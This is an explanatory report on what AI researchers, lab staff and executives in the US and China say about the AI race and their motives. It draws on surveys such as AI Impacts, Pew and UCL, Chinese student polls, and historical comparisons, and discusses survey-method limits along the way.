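# What AI researchers and lab staff say about the AI race and their own motives

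## Who is being asked, and about what

The "AI race" usually means the competition between companies, and between countries, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The leading companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main countries are the United States and China. For about a decade, researchers, pollsters and journalists have asked the people who do the technical work whether the race is real, whether their own side should win it, whether they would do military work, why they chose their employer and how hard that employer pushes them.

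The answers bear on what could slow the race or make it safer. To slow down, people who build AI because they fear a hostile state will need different reassurance than people who build it for money or the credit of being first.

### The motives, and race pressure

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. The definition doesn't specify the reward, and people can want different ones. People with a geopolitical motive want their own country or bloc to lead in AI, or fear that a rival state will. Anthropic expresses this motive as a company in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies must lead, not authoritarian regimes. People with a commercial motive want revenue, market share,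 pay or equity. People with a prestige motive want recognition, either for getting a result first or for belonging to the leading team.

Race pressure is the felt need to work or release faster, or with less caution, because a rival might get there first. Any of the motives can add to it, but it also depends on what other people are doing. Askell and colleagues describe how one company can move faster by spending less on safety. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to regain their places. The companies end up in much the same order as before but with riskier products, even if none of them wanted this.

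*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff but raised their risk of a setback at the finish. The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In analyses added afterwards, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker, because the effect is statistically significant in one version of the full model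 (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The players had no career or national interest at stake, so the game offers little evidence about motives, but it does suggest that pressure can arise from the contest alone, even among people who aren't especially drawn to risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that the US government should race, defines a race by motive. An actor races to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) if its actions are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. A lab that ships quickly because customers will pay isn't racing in this sense. Askell and colleagues define a race by its rewards, so under their definition the same lab is racing if finishing first brings the largest reward. Someone who answers a question about "the AI race" may have either definition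 in mind.

### Why the remedies differ

If the commercial motive dominates, other industries offer some guidance. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market forces have made safety failures expensive for the company responsible. AI companies seem to face weaker versions of the same incentives. A national government could strengthen them with rules that bind every domestic competitor, so no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying.

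None of this applies to a foreign rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but struggles to do so beyond a sovereign state's borders. Someone who mainly fears another country may even see a domestic safety law as helping that country. An agreement that each side can verify, or good evidence that the other side isn't racing, would help address that fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separates these levels in his plan for slowing down: a step his company can take alone; coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of which is impossible without government support; and coordination with authoritarian governments, where he sees verification as a serious difficulty.

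Some of the best evidence on prestige comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive that scores each structure for quality. The proteins likely to bring the most acclaim attracted more competitors. Teams finished them over two months sooner than those likely to bring the least, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between potential acclaim and lower quality was weaker among federally funded groups whose mission is to cover the range of protein shapes. These groups do the same sort of science but have less reason to care who is first, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals.

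That suggests rewarding people for something other than priority, which neither a treaty with China nor a liability law would do. Whether this would work in AI is a guess, since solving a protein structure doesn't earn scientists equity, as AI work can. Scientists also rush even when second place is worth something. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race to publish were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, though the winners got more attention.

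The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when one motive goes away and others remain. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined it to deter a German bomb, and asked to leave when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. But according to *Rotblat Account*, the German threat had been the main motive for many of his colleagues too. They most often told him they were staying out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought of the American lives that a quick end to the war with Japan would save, and some feared for their careers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had let slip over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. All this is Rotblat's recollection, and having left, he isn't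 the most neutral witness on those who stayed. But if he is roughly right, a poll at Los Alamos in 1943 would have correctly found that a geopolitical motive was widespread, and that finding would have been a poor guide to what people did once the German threat had gone.

One person can easily hold all the motives at once. Imagine an engineer, Nadia, who trains models at a frontier lab. She thinks it would be dangerous for China to get ahead, and tells her parents so when they ask about her job. Much of her pay is in shares, whose value depends on the next release. She would also like to beat a former classmate, now at another lab, to a result they both worked on as students. When the classmate's lab announces a launch, Nadia's team cuts a three-week safety test to one week. She probably couldn't say how much of that race pressure came from China, how much from the shares and how much from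 the classmate. A treaty would settle only her worry about China. If a survey asks for her "main reason" for doing the work, she will choose one, quite likely the one she tells her parents.

Company leaders also mix their reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also writes that Anthropic's example influences other companies more when it leads, though being ahead "also accelerates the field".

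### Four groups of respondents

Reports on what "AI experts" think often run together people who know different things and have very different powers.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the easiest to find, because the conferences list their names with their papers. The AI Impacts surveys, the best-known polls of AI researchers, draw on this group. Many of them are academics or doctoral students. They know the methods, and they know from experience the competition to publish first. Unless they also work at a frontier lab, they don't know what its unreleased models can do or how it chose a release date. Most know about Chinese state policy only from the news. They can decide what to study, what to publish and where to work.

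Many more people work with AI across industry, at banks, hospitals and software firms, mostly adapting models that others trained. They can report on ordinary competition, such as a manager who wants to release an AI feature before a rival does. They can recommend a supplier or object to a particular use, but they have little influence over the speed of frontier AI development except as customers.

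Technical staff at the frontier labs see the unreleased models and the schedules, and they know when a team has shortened a test, but mostly only at their own company. Confidentiality also limits what they can tell a surveyor. They have little formal say over strategy, though a few have a good deal of leverage because they are so hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, and describes how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi takes as a sign that its tolerance for dissent has limits. Because so few staff have this leverage, a survey that averages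 over all technical staff will mostly reach people without it.

Executives set the pace and know their companies' finances, plans and talks with governments, but what they say also serves their companies' interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report about a 2017 meeting between OpenAI's Sam Altman and American intelligence officials. Altman warned them that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. Calls for caution can also serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the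 public. A belief can be both sincere and good for business, and outsiders can seldom tell from public statements how much an executive is motivated by conviction and how much by business interest.

Executives and staff sometimes sign the same statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and many members of technical staff. They write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A chief executive who signs this is explaining why he doesn't slow his company down when he has the power to, while an engineer is closer to reporting what she sees around her, and the signature count doesn't distinguish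 between them.

### What a question can ask

Some survey questions are about facts, such as whether China is racing towards AGI, and a respondent's opinion on these deserves about as much weight as their knowledge of the subject. Some people who have studied this question doubt the usual answer, which is yes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that there is currently no real race between the US and China. An article in Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive plan of its national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, but the article is based largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent. Surveys can also ask what respondents think *other* people believe, which researchers call a second-order belief. These beliefs matter in a race because a manager who wrongly expects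 every rival to cut corners has a reason to cut them too.

Respondents who believe there is an AI race don't necessarily support it. Leo Gao, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. He doesn't explain in that comment why he works at OpenAI.

Answers about why people do their own work are the hardest to interpret, because only the respondents can observe their motives directly, and they have a stake in how those motives look. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, and the respondent may well believe them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists profit and national security among the forces behind AI development, along with the human tendency, which developers share, to see oneself as doing good.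 Employers can also influence which reasons people give. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He wants those companies to copy the practice, and he finds that they usually become more interested in it. The reason these recruits give may be true but incomplete, since someone who also joined for the shares would be mentioning only the practice.

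A single question can also combine different motives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the risk from competition as developers or "state-like actors" rushing out AI "to maximize strategic or economic advantage". One expert may rate that risk as severe because of competition with China and another because of pressure from investors, but their ratings will look the same.

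### Some survey vocabulary

The sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws the people it invites. A list of conference authors leaves out lab engineers who never publish, however carefully the surveyors sample from it. Nonresponse bias is the error caused when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. If the most overworked people at a lab ignore the invitation, a survey of overwork will understate the problem. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or context rather than its substance. For example, people may respond differently to "Should your lab finish its safety tests?" and "Should your lab delay its release?" even when both questions describe the same decision. Statisticians can estimate the size of some of these errors.

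A stated preference is what a person says they want or would do, while a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, given the options they had. Hill and Stein have evidence of both, which is unusual. The protein archive records what scientists did. In a separate survey experiment, they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Reassuringly, the answers showed the same pattern as the archive, with faster work and fewer quality checks where researchers believed the competition was stiff.

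Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos because they feared for their careers, so their staying doesn't show that they wanted the bomb. When Rotblat himself left that Christmas, an exit interview would have recorded the wrong reason. The intelligence chief there had a dossier that made him out to be a spy, and although Rotblat showed that it was worthless, the chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

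## Large surveys of published AI researchers

Surveys have reached thousands of published AI researchers. Most of the questions are about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect society, and very few are about competition. The answers show researchers' views of the race only indirectly, and it's easy to read too much into them.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2016 and 2022 surveys sampled researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2022 invitations went to a random half of those researchers. For 2023, Grace's team added three conferences and a journal.

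The 2023 survey is the largest of the four. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. They received 2,778 responses, a 15 percent response rate among working addresses. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers would have no special reason to open it. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). This matters somewhat here because such authors are probably more likely than a doctoral student to run a team or influence a lab's plans.

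The team put most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that the survey could cover more topics without tiring people. That is why 675 people answered the question about the speed of progress while 1,345 rated a list of worrying scenarios. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, so the smaller numbers are not a sign that people skipped the awkward questions. Since the 675 were a random draw from all the respondents, their answers should resemble those of the full 2,778, with a wider margin of error. The team also randomly varied the wording of some questions, which sometimes changed the answers considerably.

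Much of the questionnaire consists of forecasting questions. Respondents estimated when AI would manage 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a long-standing mathematical problem, and when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the latter by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They also judged how likely AI was to set off an explosion of technological progress, and how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half the funding or half the research effort. The other questions cover safety research, the chance of human extinction, how fast AI should progress, and how much concern various social harms deserve. AI Impacts' summary of the survey gives the wording of the main questions, and none of them is about a race between companies or rivalry between states.

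Some of the instructions kept respondents from considering the AI race. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year "if they chose to", and respondents had to ignore whether any lab would. When they forecast human-level AI, they had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, which presumably excludes a war between great powers. These instructions make sense for a technical forecast, but a race depends largely on what labs choose to do, and some of the worst ways it could end involve that sort of disruption. Respondents also estimated what past funding had achieved, but they were not asked to explain why anyone had spent the money.

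### Preferred speed and race pressure

In the question closest to the subject of the race, Grace and her colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 5 percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". Overall, 35 percent wanted slower progress and 38 percent faster, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 675.

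The question included an instruction to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Under that assumption, nobody would fall behind by slowing down, so respondents were choosing a speed for a world without race pressure. The 35 percent therefore does not measure how many people feel the race has gone too far.

Nadia, the imaginary engineer whose team cut a safety test from three weeks to one, could sincerely answer "much slower." If every project slowed equally, her former classmate's lab would also launch later, and her team could restore the three-week test. She wants slower progress partly because she is under pressure to go fast. A colleague who hopes AI will find a treatment for his father's illness might answer "much faster" even though nobody is pressuring him to hurry. None of the answers fits someone who wants American labs to speed up and Chinese labs to slow down.

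Measuring race pressure would take at least two questions: how fast respondents want their own lab to move if its rivals keep to their present speed, and how fast they want it to move if everyone changes speed together. The gap between the answers would roughly measure the pressure. The AI Impacts question is like the second, but it is about the whole world instead of the respondent's own lab.

Opinion may have shifted towards slowing down since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result is only loosely comparable with the 35 percent from 2023, because the earlier question covered AI progress in general and offered no option to stop. Most researchers could favour slowing down and still be under a great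 deal of pressure to race, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were.

### Safety, power and catastrophe

Respondents agreed more about safety research, which the questionnaire defined as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than making it more capable. Of 1,329 respondents, 70 percent thought this research should be a higher priority for society than it is, and 8 percent thought it should be a lower priority. The 70 percent share was larger than in 2016, but only slightly larger than in 2022.

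Respondents could agree with this without giving anything up, since "society" doesn't specify whose budget or release date would suffer. Their answers to narrower questions were less emphatic. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system with slightly wrong goals could do great damage while doing exactly what its makers had asked. About 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30 percent thought it less valuable. This problem is only one part of safety research, but the gap suggests that researchers who support safety work don't necessarily think they should spend their own time on it.

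Respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. On misuse and concentrated power, the shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern were 86 percent for the spread of false information, 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent for AI widening economic inequality.

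A high rating for the item on authoritarian rulers is poor evidence of a wish to beat China, even though the item sounds like the geopolitical motive. The scenario is about rulers and their own people, and it names no country. Someone who wants democracies to win the race would probably rate it highly, but so would someone who wants nobody to build the technology because it would help dictators everywhere. Grace and colleagues also point out that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

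Many respondents also thought the work could end very badly. Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 percent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same median for the first survey, as does AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* for the 2022 survey. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or a similar catastrophe, though "industry" here includes far more than the frontier labs.

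The survey can't show why people work on something they think has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe. Race pressure is one possible reason, but they might also expect the benefits to be worth the risk, think their own contribution is too small to matter, or work on an application unconnected to the danger.

### Companies, regulation and who benefits

Two later surveys included more questions about institutions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared AI experts in the United States with the general public. They surveyed 5,410 adults from a nationally representative panel in August 2024, ran a separate survey of 1,013 experts, and interviewed 30 of those experts at length. Pew left the expert results unweighted because there is no census of AI experts to weight them against,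 so they describe only the experts who answered.

The other survey comes from University College London. The team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and then a paper on researchers' concerns, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team drew its sample from researchers with papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online archive where papers often appear before a journal or conference has accepted them. It emailed a random 99,516 of these researchers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents named 92 countries, most often the United States (25 percent), and 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

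The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts puts the London response rate at 4 percent, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent. The figures differ mostly because 7,595 people started the questionnaire, and the lower figure counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team used. The London team also did not pay participants. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and so hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The AI Impacts design looks stronger for estimating what share of the field holds a view. The London survey has the advantage of an open question, which shows what comes to people's minds without a list to choose from.

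Researchers tend to be hopeful about AI's overall effect but worried about how its benefits and harms will be distributed. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), a news report, reports that 56 percent of Pew's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. In the London survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but large majorities worried that some members of the public would benefit more than others and that the harms would fall unevenly. The AI Impacts results show a similar concern about inequality.

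Pew Research Center found that AI experts shared the public's worry that regulation would fall short. Almost all of the London respondents thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects. These answers suggest that few researchers oppose in principle the kind of domestic rules and liability that could restrain a commercial race. The answers don't show whether researchers would still support such rules if they thought the rules would help a foreign rival.

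A majority in the London survey also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. University researchers have their own reasons to agree, because companies can outspend them and hire away their students. One respondent's greatest worry about AI was that the most advanced research is not done in universities. But researchers in industry didn't always side with companies. Forty-three percent of them said companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train models on text and images, compared with 47 percent of academic researchers.

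One item in the London survey is about speed, and unlike the AI Impacts question it doesn't assume that everyone speeds up together. Respondents said whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". Those who believed AGI was inevitable, 51 percent of the sample, were much more likely to agree. This fits the reasoning that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it had better be us. It also fits plain enthusiasm, since Tech Brew (2025) reports that the same people were more likely to see more benefits than risks overall. But 5 percent of them named existential risk or AI alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of disbelievers. The answers don't show whether anyone who believed AGI was inevitable had a rival in mind.

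The open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, with up to three labels per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent. Power concentration got 3.9 percent, AI development for profit 3.2 percent, the conduct of big technology companies 2.1 percent and the speed of development 1.6 percent. Geopolitics got 0.2 percent, or roughly seven people, one of whom feared a new cold war.

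This is the most direct comparison of commercial and geopolitical concerns in any of these surveys. Worries about profit alone were about sixteen times as common as worries about international conflict. But respondents could name only one main worry, and people tend to name the harm they fear, not its cause. A researcher who thinks competition with China makes labs careless may well have written "misuse" or "unsafe systems". The question was also about AI in general, not the respondent's own work. Someone who fears that companies care only about profit is describing other people's motives, and might work for one of those companies. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, but this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain.

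### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The surveys so far asked people for their own opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) also asked them to predict how the respondents as a group would answer. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots, on disputed questions in their field between May and June 2022.

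One of the clearest mismatches was over scaling, which means making a model larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve the field's real-world problems. They also overestimated the field's faith in benchmarks, the standard tests on which labs compete for the top score, and underestimated how many colleagues valued the study of linguistic structure and work with other sciences. These errors all made the field look keener on big models and high scores than it was. Michael and colleagues also found that respondents split almost exactly in half on the importance of AGI.

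Such errors might feed competition. A research director who doubts that scaling will work, but thinks nearly everyone else believes in it, has a reason to buy chips anyway in case her rivals are right. A student who finds benchmark scores uninformative may chase them because he thinks reviewers and employers care about them. Both behave as believers would, so anyone watching will count them as believers. Progress since 2022 suggests that many of the doubters were wrong about the technology, but that doesn't make researchers' guesses about each other's opinions any more accurate.

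Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject something but go along with it because they think most others accept it. This could happen in an AI race. Suppose each of five labs would spend two extra months testing a new model if at least three of the other four did the same. If they all knew this about one another, all five could test. But if each believes that only one of the others would wait, none of them waits. Each lab then sees its rivals release early, as it expected, and wrongly takes this as proof that they never wanted to wait.

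In that case, a credible survey of the five labs might be enough to change the outcome. The example depends, however, on the condition each lab attached to waiting. If a lab gained by releasing early whatever its rivals did, it would learn from their preference for waiting only that it could get further ahead. Only an enforceable agreement or a law would change its behaviour. The account by Askell and her colleagues, in which a company improves its position by cutting safety spending, is closer to this harder case. The situation may well differ from lab to lab, and a lab's leaders may not know which case they are in.

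The NLP survey shows that researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views on technical questions, but not that they misjudge one another's willingness to slow down. Grace and colleagues asked about other researchers' views in 2023, but only about timing. Of the 671 respondents asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, only 10 percent said "a lot", even though the forecasts varied enormously. Similar questions about the race would be simple to write. A survey could ask staff at each frontier lab whether they would accept a two-month delay if their rivals accepted one too, and then what share of staff at the other labs they think would say yes.

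## Views of US–China competition in both countries

Surveying lab staff about whether they would wait if their rivals did is harder when some of those rivals are in another country. The survey needs respondents in both countries and questions in two languages, and some respondents may be wary of discussing their government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, as future work, surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and how best to address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

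The existing evidence is patchy because international surveys of AI researchers have included few people in China, and the respondents to two surveys run in China were mostly students and people outside AI.

### What the profession says about the rivalry

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society based in the United States, convened 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of their field. Their report, AAAI (2025), contains the panel's opinions and the results of a survey of the society's community. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who chaired the panel, gives her own view of the race in the introduction, rather than a survey finding. She writes that companies and countries "compete fiercely and globally to lead the AI race". She thinks the rivalry may affect access to research results and infrastructure, as well as efforts at global governance,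 and that this makes international cooperation in research more necessary. No panel member or outside contributor to the chapters lists an affiliation with an institution in China, so the report presents the rivalry as seen from the US side and from third countries.

The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. Fifty-three percent were in North America and 20 percent, or about 95 people, were in Asia. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, and the report warns that the second group selected itself. Answers about geopolitics would carry the same risk of self-selection, since researchers who often think about China are more likely to pick that topic.

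O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 percent of the AAAI respondents gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to "the direct pursuit of AGI". Most respondents therefore say that AGI, often described as the goal of the race, is not their first priority. But the choice was fairly easy, because few people would turn down an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and the question didn't mention what rivals might do.

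### Whether safety needs cooperation

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, included a question about the United States and China in an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through "Treehole" platforms, online forums open only to each university's current students. They asked the questions in Chinese and paid each participant a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). They did not select students for any connection with AI, so the results describe an educated elite from which Chinese labs are likely to recruit, not the labs' staff.

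About 61 percent of the students disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26 percent agreed and 14 percent were neutral or uncertain. Corvino and Li take this to mean that most students think safe AI requires cooperation. That is probably right, although students who expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries do would also have disagreed. Probably few students were that pessimistic, because 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which would have reduced the share who disagreed.

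A student can think cooperation is necessary without expecting it to happen. For example, a student might believe that AI will be dangerous without a deal, but that the Americans will never keep one, so China had better be ahead. That student could give the same answer to the question as one who wants the two countries to work together and thinks they can.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but they were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

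Corvino and Li also had students rank the risks of AI. "Increased political tension" came fifth by first-choice votes, behind surveillance or loss of privacy, existential risk, misinformation and wealth inequality. It rose to fourth when they counted the full rankings. The phrase could equally mean tension within China or with the United States, so the ranking shows only that students were concerned about some sort of conflict, though it wasn't their main concern.

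### How freely people in China can answer

Corvino and Li point out that people in authoritarian countries may give the answers they think the authorities want. They describe two of their questions as political, the one on cooperation with the United States and one on regulation, where 85 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Both results match the government's preferences. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give an ID from WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, to be paid, and some might well have worried about who else could see it.

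Corvino later wrote in an online comment that the respondents had been very casual about the survey and mostly amused, because personal surveys are so unusual in China, though he added that this was "just vibes". The ranking of risks is slightly better evidence that students answered candidly. Surveillance or loss of privacy got the most first-choice votes, at 27 percent, which seems an unlikely choice for students trying to please a state that has invested heavily in cameras and facial recognition. Some of them may have been thinking of surveillance by companies, however.

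If some students chose cooperation because it seemed the safe answer, the 61 percent overstates support for it. Those students didn't necessarily hold more hawkish views, since some may have had no opinion. A question about whether China *ought to lead* in AI could instead overstate support for Chinese leadership, because a patriotic yes is also a safe answer. Surveys in the United States can have the same problem, since a Chinese citizen working at a California lab on a temporary visa may worry about how either government would view an answer about the rivalry.

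### Reasons to build something dangerous

The AI Impacts surveys found that many AI researchers think the technology could end in catastrophe, which raises the question of why they work on it. One possible reason is fear of a rival state. The same question arises in China, where people mostly gave other reasons.

Zeng and Sun (2023) ran a survey in China between May and July 2021 for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI and its ethics. The team shared the survey link through WeChat, where anyone who had it could respond, and collected 1,032 valid answers. About 14 percent of respondents were AI scholars and another 15 percent worked in AI research and development, roughly 300 people in total. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other occupations. The team also invited 63 holders of academic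 honours through Chinese scientific societies and a Beijing research institute. The others found the survey through social media and chose to take it, so there is no response rate and no way to tell which part of the field they represent.

The survey defined "strong AI" as AI at or above human level. Seventy-seven percent of respondents thought people should develop it, and 68 percent thought it posed a risk to human existence. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent must have held both views. Both figures were slightly higher among respondents with academic honours, at 79 and 72 percent.

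Zeng and Sun list reasons that this distinguished group gave for developing AI, including higher productivity, less work for people, help in preventing natural disasters, and exploring the universe. The list doesn't include national strength or developing AI before the Americans do. The dangers that respondents described in their own words concerned relations between people and machines, or between rich and poor, rather than between countries. The most common danger they described was losing control of the AI.

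This is weak evidence that geopolitical motives were rare. Zeng and Sun summarised the written answers but didn't count them, and questions about what strong AI would do for "humans" invite answers about humanity. The survey also closed more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and Zeng and Sun note that few people were discussing artificial general intelligence at the time. But the survey does show that people can support building something they consider dangerous without mentioning a rival, so an American researcher who holds the same two opinions may have reasons other than China.

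The answers to Corvino and Li's question about a pause support the same point. They asked students whether they would support stopping the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43 percent were against and 35 percent in favour. As with the AI Impacts question about speed, nobody would fall behind, so students who opposed the pause apparently weren't worried about China losing ground. Some may have doubted that the Americans would stop. Others probably wanted the benefits sooner, given how optimistic the students were.

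Chinese opinion varies even on the danger of AI. Only 17 percent of the students surveyed in 2024 were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 68 percent of respondents in Zeng and Sun's survey saw an existential risk. The surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions, and a person can accept that a risk exists without being worried about it.

### Comparing researchers by country

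The survey samples mostly don't allow researchers in the two countries to be compared on the same questions. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) draws on a 2019 survey of authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, which also covered trust in governments and militaries. Of the 524 people who completed it, 209 lived in the United States and 21 in China. Even if those 21 were a random sample, a result of 50 percent among them would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the US group, so only a very large difference between the countries would show up.

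The London survey did better, at least in numbers. About 300 of its respondents worked in China, which is 8% of those who gave a country and roughly as many AI specialists as Zeng and Sun reached. But O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English and found people to invite through papers in English. That favours researchers with foreign co-authors or foreign degrees, who may see the rivalry differently from an engineer who has spent her whole career at a company in Shenzhen. The team tested whether people's greatest worries varied with gender, sector and several attitudes, but did not test whether they varied with country.

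In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in about 74. One could argue from this gap that Chinese researchers race harder because they expect such AI sooner.

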